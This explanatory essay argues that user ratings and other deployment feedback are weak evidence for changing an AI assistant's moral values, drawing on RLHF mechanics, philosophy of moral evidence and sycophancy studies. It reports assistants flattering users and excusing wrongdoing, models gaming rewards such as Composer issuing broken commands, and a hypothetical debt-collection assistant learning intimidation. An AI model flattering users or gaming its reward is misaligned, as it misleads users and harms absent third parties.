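# Why deployment feedback is weak evidence for revising an AI system's moral values

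## How deployed AI systems learn from use, and what is claimed about their values

Companies that build AI assistants keep changing them after release, partly in response to how people use them. Deployment feedback is any signal from a released system's use that can change its later behaviour, such as ratings, return visits, sales, complaints and conversation logs. Much of it concerns ordinary quality, such as whether code ran. Some of it concerns moral questions, because people ask assistants for advice about quarrels and broken promises and then react to what they are told. An assistant has moral values in the modest sense that it has stable dispositions to judge and act one way rather than another on such questions. This definition assumes nothing about inner experience. Sceptics hold that deployment feedback gives some reason to change those dispositions, but only a weak one.

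Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she promised to help a friend move, cancelled that morning by pretending to be ill, and spent the day at the beach. The friend had to pay for movers she could barely afford. The chatbot answers that everyone needs rest and that a good friend would understand. The user feels better and clicks thumbs-up. Under the policy in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may then train on the entire conversation, even if the user had opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for training* describes a similar policy for Claude models, with storage for up to five years. The friend might have rated the answer differently, but she had no chance to rate it because she wasn't part of the conversation.

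### From a click to a changed model

Feedback of this kind can change a model's behaviour in two ways. Retraining alters the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text, so the change reaches everyone who uses the new version. Feedback can also change the context, which is what the model reads before it answers, without altering the parameters.

The standard method of retraining on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback. It starts from preference data, which record which of two or more answers a person preferred. Developers use these data to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. If answers A and B score $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is usually modelled as $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts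 the scores to fit these probabilities to the recorded choices as closely as possible. The assistant then writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Because the reward model replaces human raters at this stage, it can score millions of answers that no person has read.

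A thumbs-up rates a single answer without comparing it to another, but a reward model can still be trained to predict how likely an answer is to get one. If users who confess to lying to a friend have given more thumbs-ups to comfort than to "tell her the truth and offer to pay for the movers", the reward model will score comfort higher for new confessions too. This can happen without anyone at the company deciding that lying to a friend is acceptable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company's rewards try to capture, among other things, correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. It also reports that the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people.

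*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the heart emoji that users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The team assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a model to predict whether an answer would receive one. They then used that prediction as a reward, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts drew 28% more of them than the baseline. Its tone also became noticeably more cheerful, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

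Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has shortened the cycle to hours. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and rolling out a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p)$, or $p - 0.25$, so training favours showing suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor's larger coding model, Composer, also learns from user responses. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report new versions as often as every five hours. In their live comparison, the model's edits stayed in the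 codebase 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Neither example concerns ethics, but the same method would work on any answer that users react to.

Written replies give more information than clicks. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, analysed WildChat, a collection of over a million logged ChatGPT conversations. They found that 26.5% of user messages tried an earlier request again and included some feedback, while 1.25% expressed praise. They had a model rewrite the unsatisfactory answers using the users' complaints, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. They also summarised each user's history as a "persona" and rewarded answers that suited it. They used old logs, but expect larger gains from a model that keeps updating after deployment. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) goes further and predicts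 that learning during deployment will become essential to the next stage of development.

The context route needs no training run. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory comes from a background process that reads past chats and keeps an updated summary of the user, so that someone who once mentioned being vegetarian gets vegetarian recipes. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a similar process for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with some independence. It runs on a schedule, reviewing the agents' past sessions and rewriting their saved notes, including preferences that a whole team shares. Using stored information to tailor answers in this way is called personalisation. After the beach day, a memory might record that the user is exhausted and protective of her weekends. Until it was deleted, that memory would incline the assistant to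 take her side in her next quarrel.

The routes are not completely separate. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) starts from the observation that models often answer better after reading a user's follow-up message. It uses that ability to train the model, so information from the context ends up in the parameters.

### Why anyone would want values to change this way

The simplest reason to revise a system's values after release is that they may be wrong. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character Anthropic wants its models to have, accepts that any given version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views. It treats ethics as an open field of inquiry, more like unresolved mathematics than a settled code. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests that if the ancient Greeks had built powerful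 AI, they might have given it values that many people today would find unethical. *ProgressGym* (2024) warns of value lock-in, the entrenchment of biased values across a whole society, and identifies moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery, as the force that has historically worked against it.

Some philosophers would add that there is no finished list of values to install. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) argues that ethics always remains a work in progress and that no definitive answer to how one should live is available, even in principle. The case for revision holds either way, because even if final moral answers exist, a company may not have found them before deploying its system.

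People also learn much of what they know about right and wrong from experience. Someone who breaks a promise to a friend may learn from the friend's reaction how much the promise mattered. Users tell a popular assistant about more broken promises in a day than anyone hears about in a lifetime, and it seems wasteful to prevent it from learning anything from them.

Even if an AI system's values should be correctable, it remains an open question what should correct them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* calls for systems that respond to evolving moral views and, in the same passage, warns that letting their goals drift unintentionally would be a serious mistake. Retraining a system on users' clicks could make it respond to evolving moral views, or it could cause unintended drift.

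### The argument

The case against relying on deployment feedback has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The signals track users' approval, their engagement (how much and how often they use the product) and the interests of businesses, and they come from a skewed sample of people.
2. Those things are poor guides to whether a moral judgement is correct.
3. Training moves a system towards whatever its signal rewards.
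4. So a system that revises its values by these signals will tend towards sycophancy and local accommodation.

Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or excusing a user who should be corrected or challenged. Local accommodation means adopting the moral views of whichever user, group or business the system is serving.

The first premise describes how the products work, and the items it lists are harder to separate than they appear. Meta's team chose hearts as its signal of approval partly because they correlated with engagement. A rise of ten percentage points in a new user's share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

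The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which Jackson and colleagues at Cursor give a reason to doubt. They argue that real users trying to get something done are harder to fool than a benchmark, so each attempt by the model to game its reward becomes something like a bug report. That is persuasive for code, because a programmer usually finds out when code fails. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, shows how much depends on whether users can tell that the model has failed. The study retrained small models every night on attempts that a judge had accepted, and one of the judges used only simulated users' reactions. In an online shopping task, the users knew whether they had got the right item. For two weeks, the best version of this judge kept four of the five models close to the results of training on true outcomes, although the gains later faded. In a customer-service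 task, the customers saw the conversation but not the company's database. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

Kongsilp concludes that a user's reaction carries no information the user did not have. The woman at the beach knows less than her friend does about the effects of the cancellation, and she has a motive for not asking. Her case is also harder than the customer-service one in a way that interpreting reactions better would not fix. Kongsilp could count the customer-service failures because the benchmark recorded the true outcome, but no database records whether the friend deserved an apology, and people disagree about what could count as evidence on that question.

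The third premise is close to a literal description of what training does, as two odd cases show. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The most heavily optimised version of the model used the word in 2.8% of its responses, up from 0.72%, and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Composer began to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because its developers had been discarding examples with broken commands instead of penalising them. People noticed both faults because they looked absurd. A slight tendency to be too forgiving of users would be harder to notice, because it would look like kindness.

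Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires that users' errors be biased in the same direction. Random errors would average out over enough clicks. But suppose people who confess to something reward comforting responses 70% of the time, whether or not they were in the wrong. More clicks would then give a more precise estimate of that 70% but still not show who was in the wrong. The argument therefore depends on the empirical claim that people share such a bias.

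"Tend" is also a necessary qualifier because developers rarely train on user signals alone. Meta's version with less weight on hearts gained 9.7% more of them, lost only 4% in helpfulness and showed no repetitive farewells. Filtering also helps. When Jin and colleagues trained a model on user-guided rewrites, it gained 2.5 points in their user-based tests without quality filtering and 23.4 with it. But reward models did the filtering, so the standard for judging the feedback came from outside the feedback. A developer who wanted to filter moral feedback the same way would already need a moral standard.

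Local accommodation happens most easily when the reward differs between customers. Cursor's engineers are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which is fairly harmless when the model is learning a firm's coding conventions, since the firm is the authority on those. But an operator, meaning a business that builds a product on a developer's model and gives it its own instructions, might run a debt-collection assistant that learns from the sums it recovers. That assistant would probably come to treat frightening people as part of the job, and its measured performance would improve.

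### Facts, applications and values

Feedback might change three things about an assistant, and the argument applies to some more than others. One is its factual beliefs. If many users report that apologising by text message made a quarrel worse, the assistant can learn something about how apologies go, and the reports are decent evidence because the users saw what happened.

Deployed systems can also learn from users how a value applies to a new case. An assistant that cares about keeping promises may not know that in some families people offer to help with a move out of courtesy, and no one expects them to do it. A user who explains this changes what the assistant should do in that case, but not the value it is applying. Askell and colleagues make nearly the same distinction when they say that operators and users supply context that changes which action is best without changing the norms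 for judging it.

The third is the value itself. The assistant might come to give less weight to people who are absent from the conversation, or to treat a lie as minor whenever the liar is tired. The argument mainly concerns changes like these. The user knows first-hand what her family's customs are and how her apology went, but her wish to feel better gives her no comparable authority on how much an absent friend's interests should count.

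A thumbs-up doesn't show which part of a reply the user liked. The woman may have meant that the reply was warm, or quick, or that it guessed correctly how tired she was, but training raises the probability of the whole answer, including the part that excused the lie. The effect may also spread beyond conversations about moving house. Askell and colleagues explain that, in Anthropic's current understanding, training even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how a model understands itself. Their example is a rule to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, which could teach a model that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. Training a model to comfort people who have just confessed to something could have similarly broad effects, so a developer trying to improve the model's tone could change one of its values.

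## What counts as evidence for changing a moral view

The argument's second premise is that users' approval is a poor guide to whether a moral judgement is correct. Probability theory can express how poor a guide it is. An observation is evidence for a moral view if it is more likely when the view is correct or well justified than when it is not. This follows the general rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* that evidence supports one hypothesis over a rival if and only if it is more probable under the first. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the view is right divided by its probability if the view is wrong. A ratio of 1 means the observation does not help to decide whether the view is right.

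### What an approval is worth

Suppose users approve of 80% of an assistant's morally right answers and 75% of its wrong ones. An approval then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.75, or about 1.07. Someone who thought an answer 50% likely to be right had odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying those odds by the ratio gives 1.07 to 1, so one approval raises the probability to about 52%. The approval is weak evidence, despite the high approval rate for right answers, because users approve of wrong answers nearly as often.

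Now suppose the raters have a personal stake in the verdict. They approve of 75% of wrong answers but only 60% of right ones, because the right answer often tells them to apologise. The likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.75, or 0.8, so their approval is evidence against the answer and lowers the same 50% credence that it is right to about 44%.

A developer who knew about this pattern could treat a thumbs-down from the interested parties as evidence that an answer is right. They reject 40% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, so their thumbs-down has a likelihood ratio of 1.6 and raises the credence in the answer to about 62%. But ratings from both kinds of user arrive mixed together, and nobody has a list of morally right answers from which to calculate the percentages. Studies of how people rate advice can narrow the range of possible percentages, but they can't supply that list.

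Weak evidence can still add up. If the approvals in the first example were independent, apart from all depending on whether the answer was right, their likelihood ratios would multiply. Fifty approvals with no disapprovals would then give odds of $(0.80/0.75)^{50} \approx 25$ to 1, or about 96%, that the answer was right. A product with millions of users could collect that many approvals, which seems to answer the sceptic completely.

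The reply fails if the approvals share a cause that has little to do with the moral question. Suppose users respond only to warmth, approving of 90% of warm answers and 30% of cold ones. Suppose also that five in six right answers and three in four wrong ones are warm. The approval rates are then the same as before, 80% for right answers and 75% for wrong ones, so one approval still raises the credence to 52%. But fifty approvals now show little except that the answer was warm, and warmth has a likelihood ratio of only 1.11. Further approvals cannot raise the credence above 53%. A developer who had read the answer and noticed its warmth would learn nothing from the ratings.

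### Conditions for trusting a moral judgement

Since no one can measure the likelihood ratio of a moral judgement directly, philosophers have tended to look at how the person came to make it. The political philosopher John Rawls did this in detail in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), beginning with the person judging. A competent judge has normal intelligence, knows the facts of the case, looks for reasons on both sides, and tries to allow for their own biases. They must also be able to imagine every interest in the conflict and give each the care they would give their own.

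Rawls then picks out a smaller class, considered judgements, which competent judges make in conditions where those abilities are likely to work. The judge faces no punishment for the verdict and does not stand to gain from it. The judge has first inquired carefully into the case, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side. The judge feels certain, and competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases the same way. The conflict must also be real rather than hypothetical, and the verdict must not come from consciously applying an ethical theory, since the verdicts will later be used to test theories. Chatbot ratings meet these last two conditions fairly well, since the beach day really happened and few users consciously apply an ethical theory when they rate a reply.

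Rawls does not define competent judges by whether they reach the right verdicts or accept the right principles, because using their verdicts to support those principles would then be circular. A developer can therefore filter feedback without knowing the right answers in advance, by keeping only ratings from informed people with nothing to gain.

Even so, the conditions include a moral commitment to give equal care to every interest, which someone who thought an assistant owed its loyalty to its user might reject. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, complains that the outcome of Rawls's project was more doctrinaire from the start than its method should have allowed. That is a reason to be wary of Rawls's particular principles, but less of a reason to doubt that ignorance and self-interest distort verdicts, which people with very different moral views accept when they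 choose a referee.

Rawls expects individual predilections to cancel out once a set of judgements covers many people and a wide variety of cases. Deployment involves a great many people and cases, but a wish for comfort shared by most people who confess something to the system would not cancel out.

Considered judgements can also be mistaken, and Rawls allows a well-supported principle to overturn them. For example, people often blame someone for a trait that person could not have avoided, and withdraw the blame when someone points this out. The case for overturning a judgement is stronger if something explains the original error, such as a false belief or a narrow bias. Rawls later used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state people reach by adjusting their judgements and principles until they fit together. The woman who went to the beach might also believe that a colleague behaved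 badly when he pretended to be ill and left her with his work. She cannot easily keep both verdicts, and her stake in the one about herself suggests that she should drop it. A thumbs-up can enter this process only after someone has worked out what judgement it expresses, because a click alone cannot be consistent or inconsistent with anything.

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth took similar conditions to their limit by proposing that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. According to a reference page from the Swiss university EPFL, this observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine everything relevant, has no stake and no passions about the particular people involved, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. No user or philosopher meets all these conditions. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, replies that people only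 need to predict the observer's reactions, much as they can predict what a bat will do without having echolocation. Their predictions improve as they learn more about the case and become aware of their biases. Kawall also accepts the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's point that people are bad at spotting their own biases and need conversation with others to expose them. A user who privately rates advice about their own conduct does so without that check.

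### Looking at what caused the judgement

A debunking argument discounts a belief because the process that produced it would have led people to the same belief whether or not it was true. The fact that people hold the belief then has a likelihood ratio of 1. The best-known moral example is Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), which argues that natural selection had an enormous influence on what people value, for instance by favouring creatures that looked after their offspring. If there are moral truths independent of human attitudes, and selection had no connection with them, then our values would match those truths only by luck.

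One response is that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street thinks a simpler explanation is better. Ancestors who felt they should help those who had helped them left more descendants because the feeling led them to help, and this explanation works whether or not the feeling was accurate. Artiga (2015) defends the response in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, arguing that the three main objections to it are flawed.

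Street adds that any causal influence on moral judgement could raise the same dilemma, provided that the influence is extensive enough and that science explains it better without appealing to moral truth. A similar argument applies, on a much smaller scale, to the woman's thumbs-up. Relief fully explains her approval, and she would have felt relieved whether or not her lie was excusable, so her approval is not evidence either way. An approval debunked like this has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the ratio would be lower only if approval were biased against right answers.

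Debunking arguments are hard to confine to their targets, though. Street argues that reflection cannot rescue the realist, because people can assess their values only by using other values with the same evolutionary history. If that is correct, and moral truth is independent of attitudes, the argument undermines the judgments of Rawls's competent judges as much as the woman's. A sceptic about deployment feedback therefore needs a comparison that evolution does not affect. Natural selection influenced the woman and a stranger who hears her story in much the same way, so it gives no reason to trust one over the other. Her relief is a reason to trust the stranger more, since the stranger has nothing to feel relieved about.

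Rawls's view leaves room for this comparison, even though he declared the causes of moral judgements irrelevant to whether ethics is objective. He excludes judges who stand to gain, because he considers fear and partiality familiar obstacles to justice. In practice, this exclusion has the same effect as debunking the woman's approval.

### Preferences that adapt

The political theorist Jon Elster identified a further problem, which affects what people want as well as what they believe. In the fable behind his *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls preferences that adjust to what is available adaptive preferences. The fox no longer wants the grapes, but it would be odd to use that to justify keeping it away from them, since it stopped wanting them only because they were out of reach.

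Even asking the friend might not settle the matter. She might sincerely say she didn't mind, because after years of cancelled plans she no longer expects help. Her answer would be better informed than the woman's but still a poor guide to what she was owed.

The preface to the reissued *Sour Grapes* describes the extreme case in which preferences adapt without limit. Trying to satisfy them would then give no guidance about what to do, since anything would satisfy them. Similarly, an assistant whose users came to like whatever it told them would get high ratings no matter what values it had.

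Not every adjustment to circumstances is suspect. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that the problem is covert influence, meaning that the person who holds a preference is necessarily unaware of what explains it. Someone who deliberately decides to expect less of busy friends is not in the fox's position. But she would give the same rating as someone whose preference had adapted covertly, and questioning them might not reveal the difference, because the second person does not know why she has her preference.

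Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, also explains why a method that suits products may not suit morals. He accepts that consumers should get what they choose to the extent that their options differ only in how they affect the consumer. When the options affect other people too, those people can reasonably object to letting defective preferences decide. A user who rates the length of a reply is choosing for herself, so her preference is close to decisive. When she rates a reply about how she treated her friend, she is also judging what she owes that friend.

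### Scoring a thumbs-up

The conditions overlap enough to make a rough scorecard for the woman's approval of the chatbot's comforting reply.

| Condition | What it requires | The woman's thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Rawls wants a careful inquiry and a hearing for everyone concerned. Firth's observer knows all the non-moral facts. | Fails. She knows how tired she was, but has not heard her friend's side. |
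| Impartial | Rawls wants a judge with nothing to gain. Firth's observer is disinterested. | Fails. The reply lets her off. |
| Calm | Firth's observer is dispassionate. | Doubtful. She has just confessed, and feels better because of the reply. |
| Reasoned | Rawls wants a judge who looks for reasons on both sides. | Unknown. She may have thought for an hour or not at all. |
| Stable | Rawls wants the same verdict from competent judges at different times. | Unknown. Nobody asks her again next week. |

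Of these failures, haste or agitation could push a verdict either way, but having a stake pushes it mostly one way. Hearing only one side tends to push it in the same direction as having a stake, because the missing information is about the person who was harmed.

It would be unfair to fault the woman for giving no reasons. For Rawls, a considered judgement need not include any; it only has to state a preference in light of the facts and the interests at stake. A click is difficult to use as evidence because the data doesn't show whether the person thought carefully before making it.

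Some other thumbs-ups would be stronger evidence. A user might ask about a quarrel between two strangers, read both accounts and rate the answer with no stake in it. The woman's own approval would also be better evidence if the chatbot had advised her to tell the truth and pay for the movers. She would still be biased and half-informed, but her bias would now make her less likely to approve. Suppose people in her position approve of such advice 40% of the time when it is right and 10% of the time when it is needlessly harsh. These figures are also invented, but they give a ratio of 4, so one approval would raise a 50% credence that the advice is right to 80%. A reward model that treats every thumbs-up alike would give this one no extra weight.

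### If morality depends on human attitudes

So far this report has treated approval and rightness as separate, which many philosophers dispute. If moral truths depend on human attitudes, approval is part of what makes an act right, and there is no independent moral fact to check it against. A company with ratings from hundreds of millions of people would then have better evidence about ethics than any philosopher ever had. Discounting those ratings because they reflect what users want would be like discounting votes because they reflect what voters want.

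The objection is partly right, because some morally important facts do depend on attitudes. Street argues that even pain is bad partly because the creature that feels it takes it to be bad. The woman's thumbs-up is good evidence that the chatbot's reply made her feel better, which counts in the reply's favour on nearly every moral theory. Her feeling better is only one of several considerations, though, and nobody rated her friend's distress. Showing that approval is direct evidence of the overall verdict would require a theory of whose attitudes count and under what conditions.

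Ratings would be evidence of moral truth if simple subjectivism were correct, because on that view people who call an act right are reporting that they approve of it. Edvard Westermarck, a Finnish philosopher and anthropologist, held a view of this kind, which a lecture in the Gifford Archives traces to anthropological discoveries about how widely ethical practices vary. The lecture distinguishes it from emotivism, according to which calling an act right expresses a feeling without asserting anything. Strictly speaking, if emotivism in that form is correct, there is no moral truth for ratings to be evidence of.

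If simple subjectivism is correct, a person's sincere moral approval of something makes it right for that person. The second premise is then false, which defeats the argument, and sycophancy on purely moral questions is no longer a fault, because a user who has the facts right never needs correcting. But this would not justify training a shared model on pooled ratings. The woman's approval makes the lie right for her, her friend's disapproval makes it wrong for the friend, and a developer can't determine from either fact what values to give a model that serves them both. If anything, simple subjectivism supports personalisation, with each user's assistant agreeing with its own user. It also implies that the woman could have answered her question by introspection, but someone who asks whether she treated a friend badly usually thinks her own view of it might be wrong.

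Relativists hold that a group's standards determine whether an act is right or wrong, so on their view some accommodation of local standards is correct. But a group's standards often differ from what its members want for themselves on a given day. The woman's community may condemn pretending to be ill, and she may know it, which could be why she asked a chatbot instead of her sister. A researcher who wanted to learn the community's standard would ask members with no stake in the quarrel, or watch whom they blame. The users of a global product also belong to many groups with different standards, so their pooled ratings may not match the standards of any one group. Relativism would defeat the argument only in a crude form, which says an act is right whenever most members of the group approve of it in their own case. That form implies that breaking promises would be fine if most people excused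 their own broken promises, even if the people they let down objected.

Constructivism is more demanding. In the version Street describes, a judgement about what someone has reason to do is true if that person would hold it in reflective equilibrium, so people can be wrong about their own reasons. A man who thinks he has reason to treat members of some out-group worse is mistaken if he would give up the idea after testing it against everything else he values. The woman's thumbs-up therefore counts as evidence to the extent that her approval would survive the same test.

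Constructivism weakens the sceptic's case in one respect. Constructivists take people's attitudes as a starting point, however those attitudes arose, so the sceptic has to show that the woman would withdraw her approval on reflection, and showing that relief caused it isn't enough. She probably would withdraw it, since she would be unlikely to accept the same excuse from a friend who had left her on the pavement with her boxes. But if she thought it through, heard her friend out and still approved, a constructivist would have to take her view seriously as a truth about her own reasons.

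Ideal observer theory also makes rightness depend on attitudes, but no actual person needs to have them. As Kawall explains it, the observer's approval makes an act right and does not merely detect that it was already right. Human approval is still evidence of what the observer would approve of, and it is better evidence when the person giving it knows more and has less at stake. An ideal observer theorist can therefore agree that morality is a matter of approval and still give the woman's click almost no weight.

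Realists, on Street's definition, hold that at least some evaluative truths are independent of all our evaluative attitudes. For them, approval is evidence only if something connects it to those truths. Artiga's defence of such a connection, if it succeeds, gives realists a reason to put some trust in moral attitudes generally, but attitudes that are generally reliable can still be wrong in particular circumstances. If Street is right that no such connection exists, realists have to doubt every human moral judgement, including considered ones. That would not support revising an assistant's values based on the ratings it receives, because the ratings would be no more reliable than before and there would be nothing better to check them against.

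## What user ratings measure

Nobody can check users' ratings directly, because there is no list of morally right answers, but researchers have measured whether people rate an assistant more highly when it takes their side. The most thorough study is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026).

### How often assistants take the user's side

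Cheng and colleagues first gave three sets of messages to 11 AI models, four from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and seven whose weights anyone can download. The first set contained 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional advice columnists had already answered. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged that all 2,000 posters had behaved badly. The third contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as lying about when documents were mailed.

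The headline result, that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, is easy to misread. The underlying counts are in the preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title. On the advice requests, human advisers who took a clear stance endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, while the models endorsed it 87% of the time on average. The gap is 48 percentage points, so the models took the user's side more than twice as often.

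Most answers took no clear stance, though, and the researchers left those out of the rate. Counting them, the humans endorsed the user's action in 12% of answers and disapproved in 19%, while the models endorsed it in 25% and disapproved in 3%. The models endorsed about twice as often as the humans, but the proportional gap in disapproval was larger, with the humans disapproving about six times as often as the models.

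On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. A human replied that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home from parks without bins, whereas GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up commendable. When the models took a clear stance on the harmful statements, they endorsed the action 47% of the time on average, and the rates for individual models ranged from 22% to 71%.

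The 51% could reflect leniency or just poor prediction of Reddit's verdicts. The researchers chose only posts whose authors the community had condemned, so the human figure had to be zero, and a model that excused everybody would score 100%. Adding posts that the community had excused would help to show which explanation is right. The advice requests point to leniency, because the human advisers there could have been either lenient or strict.

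### What taking sides does to the ratings

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total, registering their analyses in advance. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts. They read a reply that either excused their behavior or agreed with the community that they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns. The model had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Participants were randomly assigned to one version or the other.

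In the live chat, participants who read replies supporting their side felt about 25% more in the right than those who read critical replies, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for imagined quarrels, where they felt 43% to 62% more in the right and were 21% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read replies excusing them.

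The flattered users nevertheless gave better ratings. In the live chat, they rated the quality of the answers 9% higher, reported 9% more trust in the model's moral integrity, and said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions.

This is close to a direct test of the debunking argument. The verdict each person heard was chosen at random, so it could not depend on who had been in the right, but people still gave favourable verdicts higher ratings. If the woman who went to the beach had taken part, her opinion of the model would probably have depended partly on which verdict she was randomly assigned.

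The bias in any one rating is modest. In the live chat, flattered users rated answer quality about half a point higher than criticised users did on a seven-point scale. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, the published confidence interval implies that a random flattered user would give a higher rating than a random criticised user about 59% of the time. A single rating is therefore weak evidence of which verdict the person heard, let alone of whether that verdict was right. But training responds to averages, and over thousands of ratings the difference would be unmistakable.

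A weakness of the live chat is that the critical model condemned everyone. The researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous quarrels, so presumably some participants had done nothing wrong and were right to mark the model down. The imagined quarrels come closer to showing that people penalise correct criticism, because outsiders had agreed that the poster was at fault. Participants still gave higher ratings to the reply that excused them. If the community was right about those four quarrels, approval had a likelihood ratio below 1, as in the earlier invented example of raters with a stake in the verdict.

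None of the three experiments had a neutral condition, so they can't show whether flattery raised the ratings or criticism lowered them. (Cheng and colleagues did try neutral replies, but participants often felt the replies took their side.) In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic one won 54.6% of the choices, when a third would be expected if people had no preference. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice, so by their own account they were not choosing it for its advice.

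In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini with versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version stayed accurate 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. When people discussed policy questions or drafted emails with the models, they rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they didn't rate the sycophantic versions above the ordinary model. With about 50 people per version in each task, the study could have missed a small difference, and neither task involved users confessing to anything. Still, it suggests that users penalize disagreement more than they reward extra flattery, perhaps because the ordinary model already agrees with them so much.

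Cheng and colleagues wrote each reply in both a friendly and a machine-like style. The style made no significant difference to how people rated the quality of the reply, but the verdict did, so correcting ratings for tone would not remove the verdict's effect. Asking users whether the assistant was fair probably wouldn't help much either. In the live chat and one of the imagined-quarrel experiments, participants were about equally likely to describe the flattering and the critical replies as objective or unbiased (7% and 8% of their written comments).

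However, users may know more than their ratings show. In *Feeling Right vs. Being Right* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 31 people talked through three moral dilemmas with an AI. They felt supported by the sycophantic answers but found the conversations unproductive. A thumbs-up button doesn't let users report both reactions.

### Are strangers on Reddit better judges?

One objection is that the Reddit verdict is also a kind of approval, because it comes from the top-voted comment. If a user's rating is poor evidence about who was in the wrong, it seems arbitrary to trust a crowd's votes.

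The Reddit voters, by contrast, are outside the quarrel and have nothing to gain from the verdict, which meets one of Rawls's conditions for trusting a moral judgement. They fail another, because they have heard only the poster's side. But people usually tell stories in their own favour, which should push the voters towards excusing the poster. A verdict against the poster is therefore stronger evidence, just as the woman's approval would count for more if the chatbot had told her to pay for the movers.

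Reddit is not an authority on ethics. The forum's users may simply enjoy giving harsh verdicts, and Cheng and colleagues accept that their judgments may reflect the norms of a particular population, but they report that the results held up when paid crowdworkers judged instead. The participants in their experiments all lived in the United States, so people elsewhere might react differently to the same replies.

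Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised a related objection in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (July 2026). Meng agrees that training on user preferences predictably produces sycophancy, but questions the comparison with humans. In a passage quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng points out that humans are also likely to be sycophantic, and that highly rated online comments may not capture real social interactions. The woman's sister, for example, might well have been gentler with her than Reddit commenters would be.

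In their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues say that the right human baseline depends on the role people expect an assistant to play. They chose judges with no stake because people often see AI systems as neutral outsiders, and they leave open whether close friends would be more or less affirming. Their answer seems fair, and it is stronger when the question is what counts as evidence than when it is how an assistant should behave. Even if an assistant should perhaps sometimes act like a loyal friend, a loyal friend's reassurance is weak evidence of who was in the wrong, and so is the gratitude it earns.

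### What people reward when they compare answers

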